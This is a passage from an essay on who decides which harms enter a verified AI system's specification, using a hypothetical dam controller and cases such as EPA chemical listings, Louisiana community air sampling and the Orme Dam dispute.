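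On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its argument was mainly legal. It said the Act does not authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, which is close to the argument it lost in 2007, but this time it relied on Supreme Court decisions from 2022 and 2024 that narrowed regulators' powers. It did not have to show that the gases had become harmless. A maintainer could remove fish from the reservoir's list in the same way, by ruling that the list covers only harms to people.

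Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and a coalition including 24 states sued in March. In April, 16 groups also petitioned the EPA to reconsider. The repeal still took effect on 20 April, Chemnick reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026). Another lawsuit, in June, challenged the procedure behind the repeal, according to Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026). On 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenged it, Lotshaw reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026).

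Another court had already ruled in January that the Department of Energy broke the law when it set up a group of climate advisers. The EPA had used the group's report in proposing the repeal. This account comes from opponents of the repeal, in *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026).

The repeal does not remove greenhouse gas limits on stationary sources such as power plants, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. It did, however, remove the limits on vehicles before the courts had decided whether doing so was lawful. Car makers need years to redesign an engine, but if a harm were dropped from a specification, the operator of a dam could install a faster gate controller the next morning. It would be safer to keep a contested harm on the list, and in the specification, until any appeal against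 its removal is over.

### Do duties explain the delays?

These cases suggest that additions are slow when listing imposes duties on someone and fast when it only records a fact. People who would bear the duties oppose the listing because delay saves them money, while a listing that imposes no duties costs few people anything.

The solvent 1-BP is a good test because the EPA put it on two lists. In April 2015 the agency proposed adding it to the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report what they emit but not to emit less. It finalized the addition that November. The agency did not add 1-BP to the hazardous pollutant list, which leads to permits and emission limits, until 2022.

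Three further cases complicate the explanation. Groups representing people with ME/CFS, a long-term illness that often follows an infection, asked in 2011 for it to be classed as a neurological disease in the American diagnostic codes. They did not get a suitable code until October 2022, although that code, like the one for long COVID, merely recorded the illness. By contrast, the EPA designated two PFAS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law in May 2024, only 20 months after proposing it, even though this exposed companies to large clean-up bills. Industry groups sued, and lost in August 2026, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's CERCLA Hazardous Substance Designation for PFOA and PFOS* reports. Finally, the repeal of the endangerment finding removed duties that its supposed beneficiaries had not asked to lose. Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *The legal reasoning behind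 the endangerment rescission*, call the repeal "largely unwanted by industry".

| Addition | Who started it | Effect of listing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-BP, hazardous pollutants | Competitors and a state | Permits, then emission limits | 11 years 3 months from petition |
| Greenhouse gases, endangerment finding | Campaign groups | Vehicle standards | 10 years 2 months from petition |
| ME/CFS, diagnostic code | Patients | Record | About 11 years from request |
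| Long COVID, diagnostic code | Patients | Record | 1 year 4 months from naming |
| 1-BP, emissions inventory | The EPA | Reporting | 7 months from proposal |
| Two PFAS, Superfund | The EPA | Clean-up liability | 1 year 8 months from proposal |

The times for the EPA's own additions are understated because they exclude any work done before the proposal. Even so, whether the list's maintainer wanted an entry seems to matter about as much as whether the entry imposed duties. Long COVID arose from a pandemic and health agencies needed to count the patients, but nobody in government felt the same urgency about ME/CFS.

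The record on 1-BP also shows little delay openly caused by its makers. Albemarle's request extended the comment deadline by a few months. The makers could not have delayed the listing in court, because the law does not allow a challenge until the EPA sets emission standards. Most of the eleven years passed inside the agency. Its staff may have moved slowly because they expected a fight over the duties, but they may just as well have put more urgent work first. Six cases chosen because they are well known aren't enough to tell which. It seems that duties make an addition harder, and that a reluctant or busy maintainer can delay any addition.

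Adding a harm variable to a verified system's specification would immediately impose a duty. When the EPA listed the solvent 1-BP, its users faced no limit on it, but a gate controller that strands fish would fail its next verification once stranding was listed as a harm. Operators would therefore have more reason to resist a new entry than the makers of 1-BP had, and the maintainer would have more reason to hesitate before adding one.

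Verification also allows a harm to be recorded before the controller is required to prevent it. Modellers could add stranding to the world model while leaving the specification unchanged for a time. The verifier could then calculate, for example, that the chance of a stranding during a season is at most 30 per cent under the current controller, and the maintainer could publish the figure. The controller would still meet the specification, but the fishing community would have an official figure to cite. The emissions inventory played a similar role for 1-BP. In 2016, 55 facilities reported releasing more than 313 tons of it into the air, and EPA cited these reports when it granted the petitions.

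A harm could stay in the recording stage indefinitely, because an operator can always ask for another season of data. The maintainer could prevent this by setting a deadline when it first records the harm. On that date, a limit would enter the specification unless the maintainer had published reasons against it.

### Who uses an open channel

The petitioners in these histories were mostly organisations: a trade association, chemical companies, state agencies and campaign groups. The long COVID patients were the exception, but millions of people around the world fell ill at the same time and could find each other online, an unusual advantage that twenty-five families who fish below one dam could not count on.

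Research on American rulemaking finds the same imbalance on a larger scale. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments from anyone. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA emission standards for pollutants on the list that 1-BP later joined. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments, and public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The imbalance was far greater before the EPA published a proposal, when industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did. A maintainer that publishes every petition and comment could still be hearing informally, and mostly from operators, while it decides what to propose.

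It is less certain whether this participation changes the rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes agencies made afterwards. Final rules tended to move towards the requests of business commenters, but not those of other groups. An earlier study of 11 rules, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden, 1998), found that businesses dominated the comments at two of three agencies, but did not find that they had undue influence. Businesses may persuade agencies partly because they send better technical information. If so, the fishing community would be at a disadvantage, because the dam's operator holds the gate logs.

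The imbalance can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a limit on closing speed would cost the operator 200,000 dollars a year in lost water and save each of 100 families 3,000 dollars' worth of fish. Together the families would gain 300,000 dollars, so the limit is worth having. If a serious petition costs 20,000 dollars, the operator will readily spend that much to oppose the limit. No single family will spend 20,000 dollars to save 3,000, and collecting 200 dollars from each family takes somebody's unpaid time.

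One remedy is to pay people to take part. California has done this for decades in cases before its utilities regulator. Participants who could not otherwise afford it can recover their costs from the utility if they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. They can claim only after the decision, so they have to find the money first and may never get it back. This suits established consumer groups better than a few families. For a list of harms, small payments in advance would probably reach more of the people the exclusion critique is about, even if some payments funded petitions that failed.

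Regulation Room, a website run by Cornell University researchers, tried to make commenting on proposed federal rules easier. It explained the rules in plain language, and its moderators asked visitors to say exactly how a rule would affect them. The site drew in people who had never commented on a rule before, but this kind of help takes a lot of staff time. Making comments easier to submit without such help can bring in fake ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. A maintainer should therefore judge petitions by the harm they describe and not by how many people appear to have signed.

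All of these remedies still depend on somebody coming forward. The Clean Air Act also lets the head of the EPA add a pollutant without a petition, though none has been added to the hazardous pollutant list that way. A maintainer with the same power could use it routinely. After a sudden gate closure, it could send someone to walk the side channels and talk to the people who fish there, including those who would never file a petition.

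## Who has to prove that a harm can be measured?

The developer of a verified AI has to prove that it is safe against every harm listed in the specification. Unless the maintainer sets a different rule, anyone who wants to add a harm has to prove that it belongs there, often with measurements that only the operator or a government could afford. This default excludes baseless claims, but also real harms that nobody has paid to study.

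Reversing the burden of proof would catch more real harms and admit more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, how many petitions are right, and how trustworthy the developer's tests are.

### What a petitioner may have to prove

A petition about stranded fish makes three claims: that fish are dying in the side channels, that the gates are killing them, and that somebody can measure the stranding well enough to write a limit. People who fish there can support the first claim with photographs, dates and counts. They will struggle to prove the second without the operator's logs. The third takes a survey and a biologist, because a community can be certain that its fish are dying without knowing how fast the water has to drop before they are stranded.

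A maintainer who asks the petitioner to prove everything will reject many true petitions. If all three claims are true, and a study the community can afford has an 80 per cent chance of confirming each one, independently of the others, the whole petition succeeds only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Testers can miss serious failures, they reason, so a clean test record is weak evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to harms outside the specification. If nobody has surveyed the side channels, the maintainer can learn very little from the lack of proof that fish are dying there.

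The definition of a guaranteed safe system does not assign the burden of proof for anything outside the specification. By default, the burden falls on whoever wants a harm added, because the old certificate stands and the controller keeps running until somebody changes the specification. The operator therefore benefits from not knowing about omitted harms, such as harm to fish.

### Rules that place the burden differently

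Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to supply evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which falls on whoever loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A rule can place the two burdens on different people.

The Clean Air Act makes the petitioner show both that a substance is harmful and that there is enough data to judge it. The "reasonably anticipated" test lowers the certainty required, which lets EPA act on animal studies before anyone has counted human deaths. But a petitioner must also provide "adequate data", according to EPA's *Amendment to the Clean Air Act Section 112 List* (2021), and the 1-bromopropane petitioners found that harder. Someone who wants a substance removed has to show that there is enough data to conclude that it can't reasonably be expected to do harm. In either case, the list stays as it is if the evidence is inconclusive.

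The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, puts much of the burden of producing evidence on companies. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year generally has to register it and submit data on its properties before selling it. Larger tonnages require more data. Registration does not certify that a chemical is safe, and authorities still bear much of the burden of persuasion, because they have to show that a registered chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

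| Rule | Who has to supply the data | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, adding a pollutant | The petitioner | The substance stays off the list |
| Clean Air Act, removing a pollutant | The petitioner | The substance stays on the list |
| REACH, selling a chemical | The manufacturer or importer | The company may not sell it |
| Verified AI, a listed harm | The developer | The system gets no certificate |
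| Verified AI, an unlisted harm | By default, whoever wants it listed | The system keeps its certificate |

A rule like REACH's would help at the reservoir. The operator would have to survey the river below the dam and publish the gate logs before the controller started operating, even if nobody had complained. The community could then compare its dates with the logs. But REACH specifies in advance which properties companies must report on, and the operator would also need a list of what to measure. Compulsory data are therefore most useful for harms that somebody already suspects. If the list covered water levels but not fish, the operator could comply in full and miss any harm to the fish.

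### Harms without a number

American agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, but they often can't put a number on everything that matters. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that the information officials need is scattered across society, and that sometimes they can estimate only a wide range. In rarer cases, they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

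Regulators often leave costs or benefits unquantified. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a White House report on 30 major rules from the 2023 fiscal year, 11 of which (36.7 per cent) "did not quantify either costs or benefits".

Scholars disagree about which way missing estimates bias regulatory decisions. The legal scholar Richard Revesz has warned that officials may in effect treat unquantified benefits as worth nothing. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), Masur and Posner observe that regulators often decline to put a monetary value on a rule's benefits, and occasionally on its costs. They argue that this may lead to too little regulation but also to too much, because an agency can use unquantified benefits to justify a rule that would fail a proper comparison of costs and benefits.

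Both dangers apply to a list of harms. A maintainer could dismiss the fish because nobody has priced them, or impose an expensive limit because somebody has said fish are priceless. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) discusses breakeven analysis, which offers a partial way out. The analyst works out how large the unquantified benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. With the earlier figures of 200,000 dollars a year in lost water and 100 families, a limit on closing speed breaks even if it saves the average family 2,000 dollars' worth of fish a year. The maintainer only has to judge whether the loss is above or below that figure, which is much easier than measuring it.

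If even that is too uncertain, the maintainer can fall back on a priority set beforehand. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes an EPA regulation involving some unquantified risks. The agency justified its decision partly by citing a congressional policy of protecting the most vulnerable people. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the founding rules of a list of harms could similarly favour people who had no part in writing the list.

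### What the EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most damaging air pollutants. It announced this in the economic analysis for its gas turbine rule, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January.

Agencies usually value avoided deaths by what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people pay an average of 10 dollars to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, preventing one expected death is worth a million dollars. In the turbine analysis, EPA (2026) argued that such figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed uncertainties about how pollution affects health and how to value deaths and discount future benefits. It also objected to using a single national average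 for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, because the effect depends on local chemistry and how many people live nearby. It questioned whether to count health gains in places where the air already meets federal standards. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and would return to dollar values when it was "confident enough in the modeling".

In the same analysis, EPA estimated that stricter limits on some turbines would cost 19.4 million dollars from 2025 to 2032, at a 3 per cent discount rate. A looser limit on certain large, efficient turbines would save between 53.2 million and 106.4 million, mainly in fuel, for a net saving of 33.8 million to 87 million dollars. EPA acknowledged that the efficient turbines would emit more nitrogen oxides than the ones it assumed companies would otherwise build. It described the possible health effects in words but did not give the extra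 pollution a dollar value to set against the saving.

Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes an EPA spokesperson as saying that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." In principle, an official can read the paragraphs about asthma and early death and give them weight. But Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion piece first published by Slate, reports that the agency has since disregarded health benefits in rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and no longer estimates how many lives a rule would save. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that when EPA repealed stricter mercury standards for power plants, it again put a dollar value on cost savings but not on health. Environmental groups and a coalition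 led by Illinois challenged that repeal in court in March 2026.

The EPA was right that national averages can be badly wrong for a particular place. But its reasons support publishing a range, and it stopped publishing any value. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* responds that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, using methods that independent scientists had reviewed, and that pollution can still do harm at levels below federal air standards. Cost estimates are uncertain too, but the agency covered that uncertainty in a few lines of its turbine analysis and kept the figures. It therefore applied a stricter standard of proof to harms than to costs, and it did not define how much confidence would be enough.

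A maintainer could do the same to the fish by keeping them on the list but removing the numerical limit on stranding. The effect would be more complete than in cost-benefit analysis, because a harm described only in words has no effect on a verifier's result.

But a verifier can work with a range, as in the health-care example. If a biologist knows only that the fastest fall fish can escape is somewhere between 5 and 15 centimetres an hour, the specification can treat any fall faster than 5 as dangerous. The operator then has to keep to that limit even if a faster fall would be safe. If the maintainer insists on a precise figure before listing stranding at all, the families are left with the risk and can do little about it. For verified AI, a petitioner should therefore have to show at most that someone can put a bound on a harm.

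### Whose measurements count

Even people who collect their own data may find that it doesn't count as evidence. In *Buckets of Resistance*, Ottinger (2010) studied Louisiana residents who sampled the air near petrochemical plants. Some homes in the Diamond neighbourhood of Norco stood 50 feet from a Shell chemical plant, and residents believed its emissions were making them ill.

Residents sampled the air with a cheap device called a bucket. A small vacuum pump removes the air from a plastic container, which makes a bag inside fill with outside air over a few minutes. They took samples when the smell was at its worst and sent the bags to a laboratory, which analyzed the air using the same chemical method as the regulators.

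Louisiana's limits for about 100 toxic chemicals applied to averages over eight hours or a year. State officials therefore sampled the air for 24 hours every sixth day, which made short bursts of pollution hard to see. Suppose the limit on the average is 12 units, the normal level is 1, and a leak raises it to 300 for 15 minutes. The average for that day is

(15 × 300 + 1,425 × 1) / 1,440 ≈ 4.1,

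well under the limit, while a bucket filled during the leak would show 300. The official sampler would also miss the leak altogether if it happened on one of the five days in six without a sample.

When residents compared their results with the state limits, officials rejected the comparison. The head of the state's toxic air monitoring told Ottinger, "You can't really take that data and apply it to an ambient air standard." He was right about what the standard measured, but the residents were arguing that short bursts also damage health and that the standard therefore measured the wrong thing. They could not make that argument with official methods, which are based on the assumption that the average is what matters.

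Using official methods also gave the residents some credibility, because regulators trusted the laboratory analysis even though they doubted the bags. In 1998, after one bucket sample from Norco showed high levels of methyl ethyl ketone and other chemicals, environmental agencies did their own monitoring and traced the chemicals to a leak at the Shell plant. Activists told Ottinger that officials almost never acted on complaints about smells unless they included measurements. In effect, residents could use their data to prove that a plant had a leak but not that the air was unhealthy.

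Shell and a neighbouring refinery later paid for a large monitoring programme that used the state's methods. They concluded that Norco's air met the standards, and regulators readily accepted that conclusion. Ottinger doubts that regulators would have given further bucket samples even the limited recognition they gave earlier ones.

Ottinger interviewed or spoke with about five regulators and ten industry scientists and engineers, and she volunteered for the group that trained the residents. Her study explains well how a measurement standard can exclude evidence. Neither her study nor the bucket samples showed that the bursts of pollution caused the illnesses.

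The lack of research on such questions is an example of "undone science", a term that the sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess, among others, use for research that nobody has funded or completed although groups outside science think it worth doing. Ottinger's article grew out of a 2006 panel on the subject that Frickel organised. A 2014 article in Issues in Science and Technology shows how the gap can persist once the monitors exist. A refinery was preparing to publish air readings on a website, and a man working on the project asked for a list of standards to explain the readings to the public. The article's author realised that the man was really asking what level of exposure makes people sick, which nobody had answered.

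A petitioner who has to cite existing studies can't proceed if nobody has done them. Official records may not show the harm either. At the reservoir, the gauge might record only the river's average level each day. A one-metre fall could then produce a similar record whether it took an hour or the whole day, though only the sudden fall strands fish. The operator could correctly report that the official data show no problem.

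Rules on measurement can change, but slowly. *Citizen Engineers at the Fenceline*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that regulators changed their approach only after two decades of community activism. In 2015 the EPA began requiring refineries to sample benzene at their boundaries and act on high readings. Even so, the University of Ottawa's *The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy* argues that American regulators have not recognised residents' short-term samples as a possible basis for new research and standards.

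### When reversing the burden is better

Suppose a maintainer receives 100 petitions, of which 30 concern real harms. If petitioners must prove the harm, and their studies detect half of the real harms and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other claims, the maintainer will on average miss 15 real harms and accept 3.5 false claims. If developers must disprove the harm, and their tests clear 80 per cent of the false claims but also 5 per cent of the real ones, the maintainer will on average miss 1.5 real harms and accept 14 false claims. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how accurate each side's evidence is and on how bad it is to miss a real harm compared with accepting a false claim.

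| Result | Petitioners must prove the harm | Developers must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Real harms missed, out of 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| False harms listed, out of 70 | 3.5 | 14 |

Reversing the burden saves 13.5 real harms from being missed and adds 10.5 false ones to the list. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real harm, *F* the cost of listing a false one, and *q* the share of petitions that are right. The average cost of mistakes per petition is

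0.5*qM* + 0.05(1 − *q*)*F* if petitioners must prove the harm, and

0.05*qM* + 0.2(1 − *q*)*F* if developers must disprove it.

The second is smaller when 0.45*qM* is greater than 0.15(1 − *q*)*F*, that is, when

*M* / *F* > (1 − *q*) / (3*q*).

If 30 per cent of petitions are right, reversing the burden of proof is better as long as missing a harm is at least 0.78 times as bad as listing a false one. If only 10 per cent are right, missing a harm has to be more than three times as bad, and if only 1 per cent are right, 33 times as bad. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the two rules work equally well if 25 per cent of petitions are right.

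For the reservoir, the burden of proof should probably fall on the operator, because a lost fishery is harder to reverse than an unnecessary limit. Where a false entry might flood homes, accepting it could be worse than leaving out a real harm, so a maintainer could set the burden separately for each type of harm.

The result also depends on the quality of the developers' tests. If their tests wrongly cleared half of the real harms, reversing the burden would miss as many real harms as before and list more false ones. If missing a real harm is as bad as listing a false one, the reversal makes things worse overall once developers' tests wrongly clear more than 15 per cent of real harms. Norco shows how a company could exceed that figure without cheating. If short bursts of pollution do make people ill, a programme that measures only averages will clear a plant that is harming its neighbours.

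### The case against reversing the burden

If petitions were easy to file, a rival, or a campaigner who wants the dam gone, could file hundreds of bad ones and leave the operator to disprove them all. In the example, the reversal reduces the total number of mistakes by only 3. Each additional false petition adds an average of 0.2 false listings, so if missing a harm is as bad as listing a false one, 15 false petitions would cancel the advantage. If missing a harm is ten times as bad, it would take more than 600.

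This objection leaves out the petitions that people don't file because the burden of proof is too heavy. Suppose another 30 real harms go unreported because the people affected can't pay for a study, but they would file if developers had to respond. Making petitioners prove harm would then miss 45 of the 60 real harms, compared with 3 if developers had to disprove it. A maintainer wouldn't see this difference in its records, because they don't include people who gave up on filing.

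Critics also fear that reversing the burden of proof would cause paralysis. A developer can show that its controller keeps the river above a certain level, but not that the controller causes no harm of any kind. A reversed burden is therefore workable only when a petition names a particular harm and a plausible way the system might cause it.

False listings can also block a verified system altogether, because a controller has to satisfy every limit at once. Suppose each false listing has a 5 per cent chance of conflicting with an existing limit. The chance of at least one conflict is about 51 per cent with 14 false listings and about 16 per cent with 3.5. If a conflict occurs, the maintainer would have to weaken a limit or leave the reservoir without a certified controller.

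### Sharing the burden

These objections count against making developers disprove everything, but the work could still be divided. The petitioner could give a credible account of the harm, with dates and places. The operator would then have to release the gate logs and show that the gates were not responsible. If the operator withheld the logs, the maintainer would assume that the gates were responsible. The maintainer would pay for the measurement from a levy on all operators, so that neither side could choose a study designed to give the answer it wanted.

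Listing the harm provisionally would protect the community during the study. The maintainer would need to set an end date in advance and say what happens if the study is late or inconclusive. The operator would gain from delay if the entry lapsed automatically, and the petitioner would gain if it became permanent. The maintainer could instead extend the provisional listing once and then decide on the evidence available, using the breakeven loss.

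Suppose such a system handled the same 100 petitions. Developers' tests would again clear 56 of the false claims and 1.5 of the real ones, and the maintainer would provisionally list the remaining 42.5. If the maintainer then paid for a study of each, and these studies detected 90 per cent of real harms and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of false claims, the final list would miss about 4.4 real harms and contain 0.7 false ones. That is better on both counts than making petitioners prove everything, and it requires public studies of fewer than half the petitions. The improvement comes from better studies, though, so the system would work only as well as its funding allowed. The developers' tests and the public studies must also fail for different reasons, because if both measured only daily averages, for example, they would miss the same harms.

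When no study can settle the matter, the maintainer can at least record what it doesn't know. The Center for Progressive Reform has published proposed guidance for cases in which an agency can't confidently estimate how likely an outcome is. The agency would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, and summarise the credible evidence. A similar record in a list of harms would stop an operator from presenting a missing number as evidence of safety. Keeping the record would take little effort, but it would not restrain the controller.

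People also need a way to challenge how the maintainer measures a harm. Ottinger concludes that the public should have a say in setting standards, because a standard can rule out people's evidence before anyone considers it. She suggests that residents could use continuous monitors, which would give regulators the averages they require and also show the bursts that those averages hide. At the reservoir, the community could petition for hourly readings of the river's level before asking for any limit on the gates. The maintainer could grant this quickly because a new gauge doesn't affect the controller's certificate. The next petition about fish would then have data to support it.

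## What if a harm cannot or should not be turned into a variable?

Around 1980, federal planners in Arizona built a decision model that they hoped would take everyone's values into account. The Yavapai community at Fort McDowell, who stood to lose most of their land to a dam, refused to have that loss measured on the same scale as flood control and water supply. The government eventually chose a different plan.

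Using an open list to answer the exclusion critique means offering people a harm variable, and some of them may see that variable as a further injury. But much of what the Yavapai objected to was having their loss priced and traded, and a formal specification can forbid a harm without pricing or trading it. Such a specification helps less when people can't safely say what they want protected, or when they object to being governed by a formal model at all.

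### The Orme Dam

For more than 40 years, the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal water agency, planned a dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet near Phoenix. Supporters saw it as protection against floods and a way to store scarce water, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai*. Cooper (2020) recounts in *Waters Resist* that the reservoir would have covered nearly two-thirds of the Fort McDowell reservation, including the tribal cemetery.

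The sociologist Wendy Espeland studied the dispute for her book *The Struggle for Water* and worked for a year as a social analyst on the bureau's investigation. In her earlier article *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994), she reports that for 30 years the bureau's documents on the dam did not mention the Yavapai. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 then required agencies to study how their projects would affect people and the environment, and to compare alternatives.

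The bureau first assessed the effect on the Yavapai in 1976. Its consultants noted that the community had survived earlier forced removals, including a winter march of about 200 miles in 1875 in which many people died. They concluded that it would probably survive this one too, because its culture had what the draft report called "vigorous survival elements". The assessment now included the harm, but the consultants had used past injuries as evidence that the community could bear another. In 1976, community members voted 144 to 57 against selling the land, according to *Fort McDowell Orme Dam Victory Days Pow Wow*.

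The 1976 report caused such anger that the bureau started again in 1978, with its largest study ever. A group of newer staff, including planners, sociologists and biologists, designed it around rational choice theory. They expressed economic effects in dollars and used a scheme of trade-offs to turn the public's preferences into numbers. In a "Social Well-Being Account", they rated and weighted every social effect, which put the removal of the Yavapai on the same scale as fewer floods and the relocation of some non-Indian residents. Sociologists call this commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common measure.

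In its simplest form, a rating and weighting scheme gives plan *a* the score

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(*a*),

where *x*ᵢ is the plan's rating on effect *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that effect. Suppose the removal rates −10 with a weight of 5, while flood protection and water supply each rate +10 with a weight of 3. The dam scores −50 + 30 + 30 = 10 and looks worth building. If the weight on removal rises to 7, the score falls to −10. The planners did in fact give the land a large weight. But to argue for 7 instead of 5, the Yavapai would have had to accept that a big enough benefit to Phoenix could justify flooding their home.

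The planners thought a common scale would make the bureau fairer by counting concerns that its engineers had often left out because they could not quantify them. To the Yavapai, the land was part of who they were, and pricing it was absurd and immoral. "You don't sell your mother," a teenager told Espeland. When the community turned down money and other land, some officials thought it was bargaining. In a review of *The Struggle for Water*, Dobbin (1999) compares the exchanges to a comedy routine in which each side keeps misunderstanding the other.

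The Yavapai also objected that the model left out a promise. When Theodore Roosevelt created their reservation in 1903, they were promised that nobody would force them off it. The model could not include this promise because it compared future conditions under each plan. "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" one man asked.

Residents still let the researchers interview them because they thought a boycott was too risky, but they took their own case to the governor. In September 1981, nearly 100 of them walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110°F (43°C), re-enacting the march of 1875. They delivered a statement written on bark, which they hoped bureaucrats would find hard to file away.

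That November, Interior Secretary James Watt rejected the dam. In his memo, he said his major reason for choosing a dam on another river was to avoid the impact on the Fort McDowell community, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tiny Yavapai Indian tribe wins battle*.

The study whose scoring the Yavapai rejected also produced the plan that saved their land. Espeland thinks the bureau would surely have built Orme Dam if the law had not made it develop an acceptable alternative. McCool, in another review of *The Struggle for Water*, credits both the community and the "number-crunching bureaucrats". Espeland (2002), in *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, says most people considered the outcome unlikely. The case is famous partly because the community won, so it can't show how often communities lose to similar models.

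Orme was a single decision by an official who could set the scores aside, and the Yavapai could try to persuade that official. A verified gate controller acts every hour, and a march would not change what it does, so any protection has to be in the specification or in a rule about when the controller may act.

### Stating, measuring and trading

The dispute over Orme ran together three things that people can do with a harm.

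| Step | At Orme Dam | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Stating it as a condition | A plan floods the reservation or it does not | The gates release water during a ceremony or they do not |
| Measuring its size | Planners rate how badly removal would hurt the Yavapai | Analysts rate how badly a release would spoil the ceremony |
| Trading it on one scale | Planners weigh removal against flood protection | The operator compares the ceremony with the value of the water |

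A verifier needs to know what conditions a system must meet, but not how bad a breach would be. The specification does give the verifier a number to check, but that number can be the probability that the system meets those conditions.

Suppose the families below the reservoir hold a yearly ceremony on a gravel bar that any release would cover. Let *g*ₜ be the gate opening in hour *t*, and let *c*ₜ be 1 while the ceremony is under way and 0 otherwise. The rule is

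if *c*ₜ = 1, then *g*ₜ = 0.

The gates would close slowly beforehand to avoid stranding fish, and a tributary would keep the river running. The model already includes the gate position, and the families supply *c*ₜ by naming the dates. Nobody has to describe the ceremony, count attendees or say what it is worth.

Engineers still have to measure the water. If the ceremony lasts 48 hours and the worst storm brings in 100 cubic metres a second, the reservoir needs 17.28 million cubic metres of empty space when the gates close. The verifier must prove that the controller can always make that room in time, so the families have to accept a limit on the ceremony's length and give some notice.

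The rule can be exact because it covers only the controller's own commands. If the families also wanted a guarantee that the reservoir would never overflow onto the bar, the verifier could only put a limit on the chance of overflow, since a large enough storm would fill any space left for it. Somebody would have to choose between, say, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the stricter limit would mean giving up more water, so the choice would again trade the risk of harm against water.

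A similar rule at Orme could have excluded any plan that flooded the reservation without the community's consent, and the planners could then have scored the remaining plans however they liked. Such a rule could also have expressed Roosevelt's promise, because it forbids an act regardless of how its results compare with those of the alternatives.

### Does the rule put a price on the ceremony anyway?

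An economist might say that the rule does put a price on the ceremony. If the operator has to drain 17.28 million cubic metres of water that it could have sold for 2 cents each, and no storm refills the reservoir, the ceremony costs it about 346,000 dollars. By keeping the rule, the maintainer seems to value the ceremony at that much or more.

But the figure measures what the operator gives up, and the controller can't use it to decide that this year's ceremony isn't worth the water. The danger is that the operator might later quote the figure every time the list is up for revision.

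Philosophers have asked whether some values can be measured on the same scale. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, someone may think neither a career in law nor one in music is better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but often it doesn't.

Espeland uses a stronger idea of Raz's, the "constitutive incommensurable". Believing that friendship can't be bought is part of being a friend, so someone who names any price for a friendship has misunderstood it. Refusing to trade Yavapai land was likewise part of being Yavapai, so a better offer could not have helped.

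People can still choose, sometimes with confidence, between things that share no common unit of measurement. Ruth Chang argues that two such goods can be comparable, and that they may be "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equal. Most people would agree that keeping a flood out of a hundred homes matters more than finishing one ceremony on time, without knowing how many ceremonies a home is worth. A maintainer could write that priority into the specification without assigning weights.

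Elizabeth Anderson objects to pricing because of the attitude it expresses. On her view, goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. A person, unlike a tool, deserves respect rather than use, and pricing something as a commodity treats it as a thing to be used. More accurate prices would not answer this objection. A rule that puts the ceremony off limits comes closer to how the families regard it, though some might still be insulted to see the ceremony listed beside limits on water levels.

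### Harms that a rule cannot hold

The ceremony is an easy case because everyone can agree when it is happening. Suppose instead that the families want the river treated with respect. One family thinks this means still water during the ceremony, and another thinks the river must flow freely. The controller can't satisfy both, as it could if one definition were just a stricter version of the other. Choosing either in code takes a side, as Selbst and colleagues warned.

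Letting people supply the meaning over time helps with harms that change with context. The families could move the ceremony after a death, and *c*ₜ would change to match. But whoever controls that input then decides what the rule means, and the verifier can check only that the controller obeys the rule as defined.

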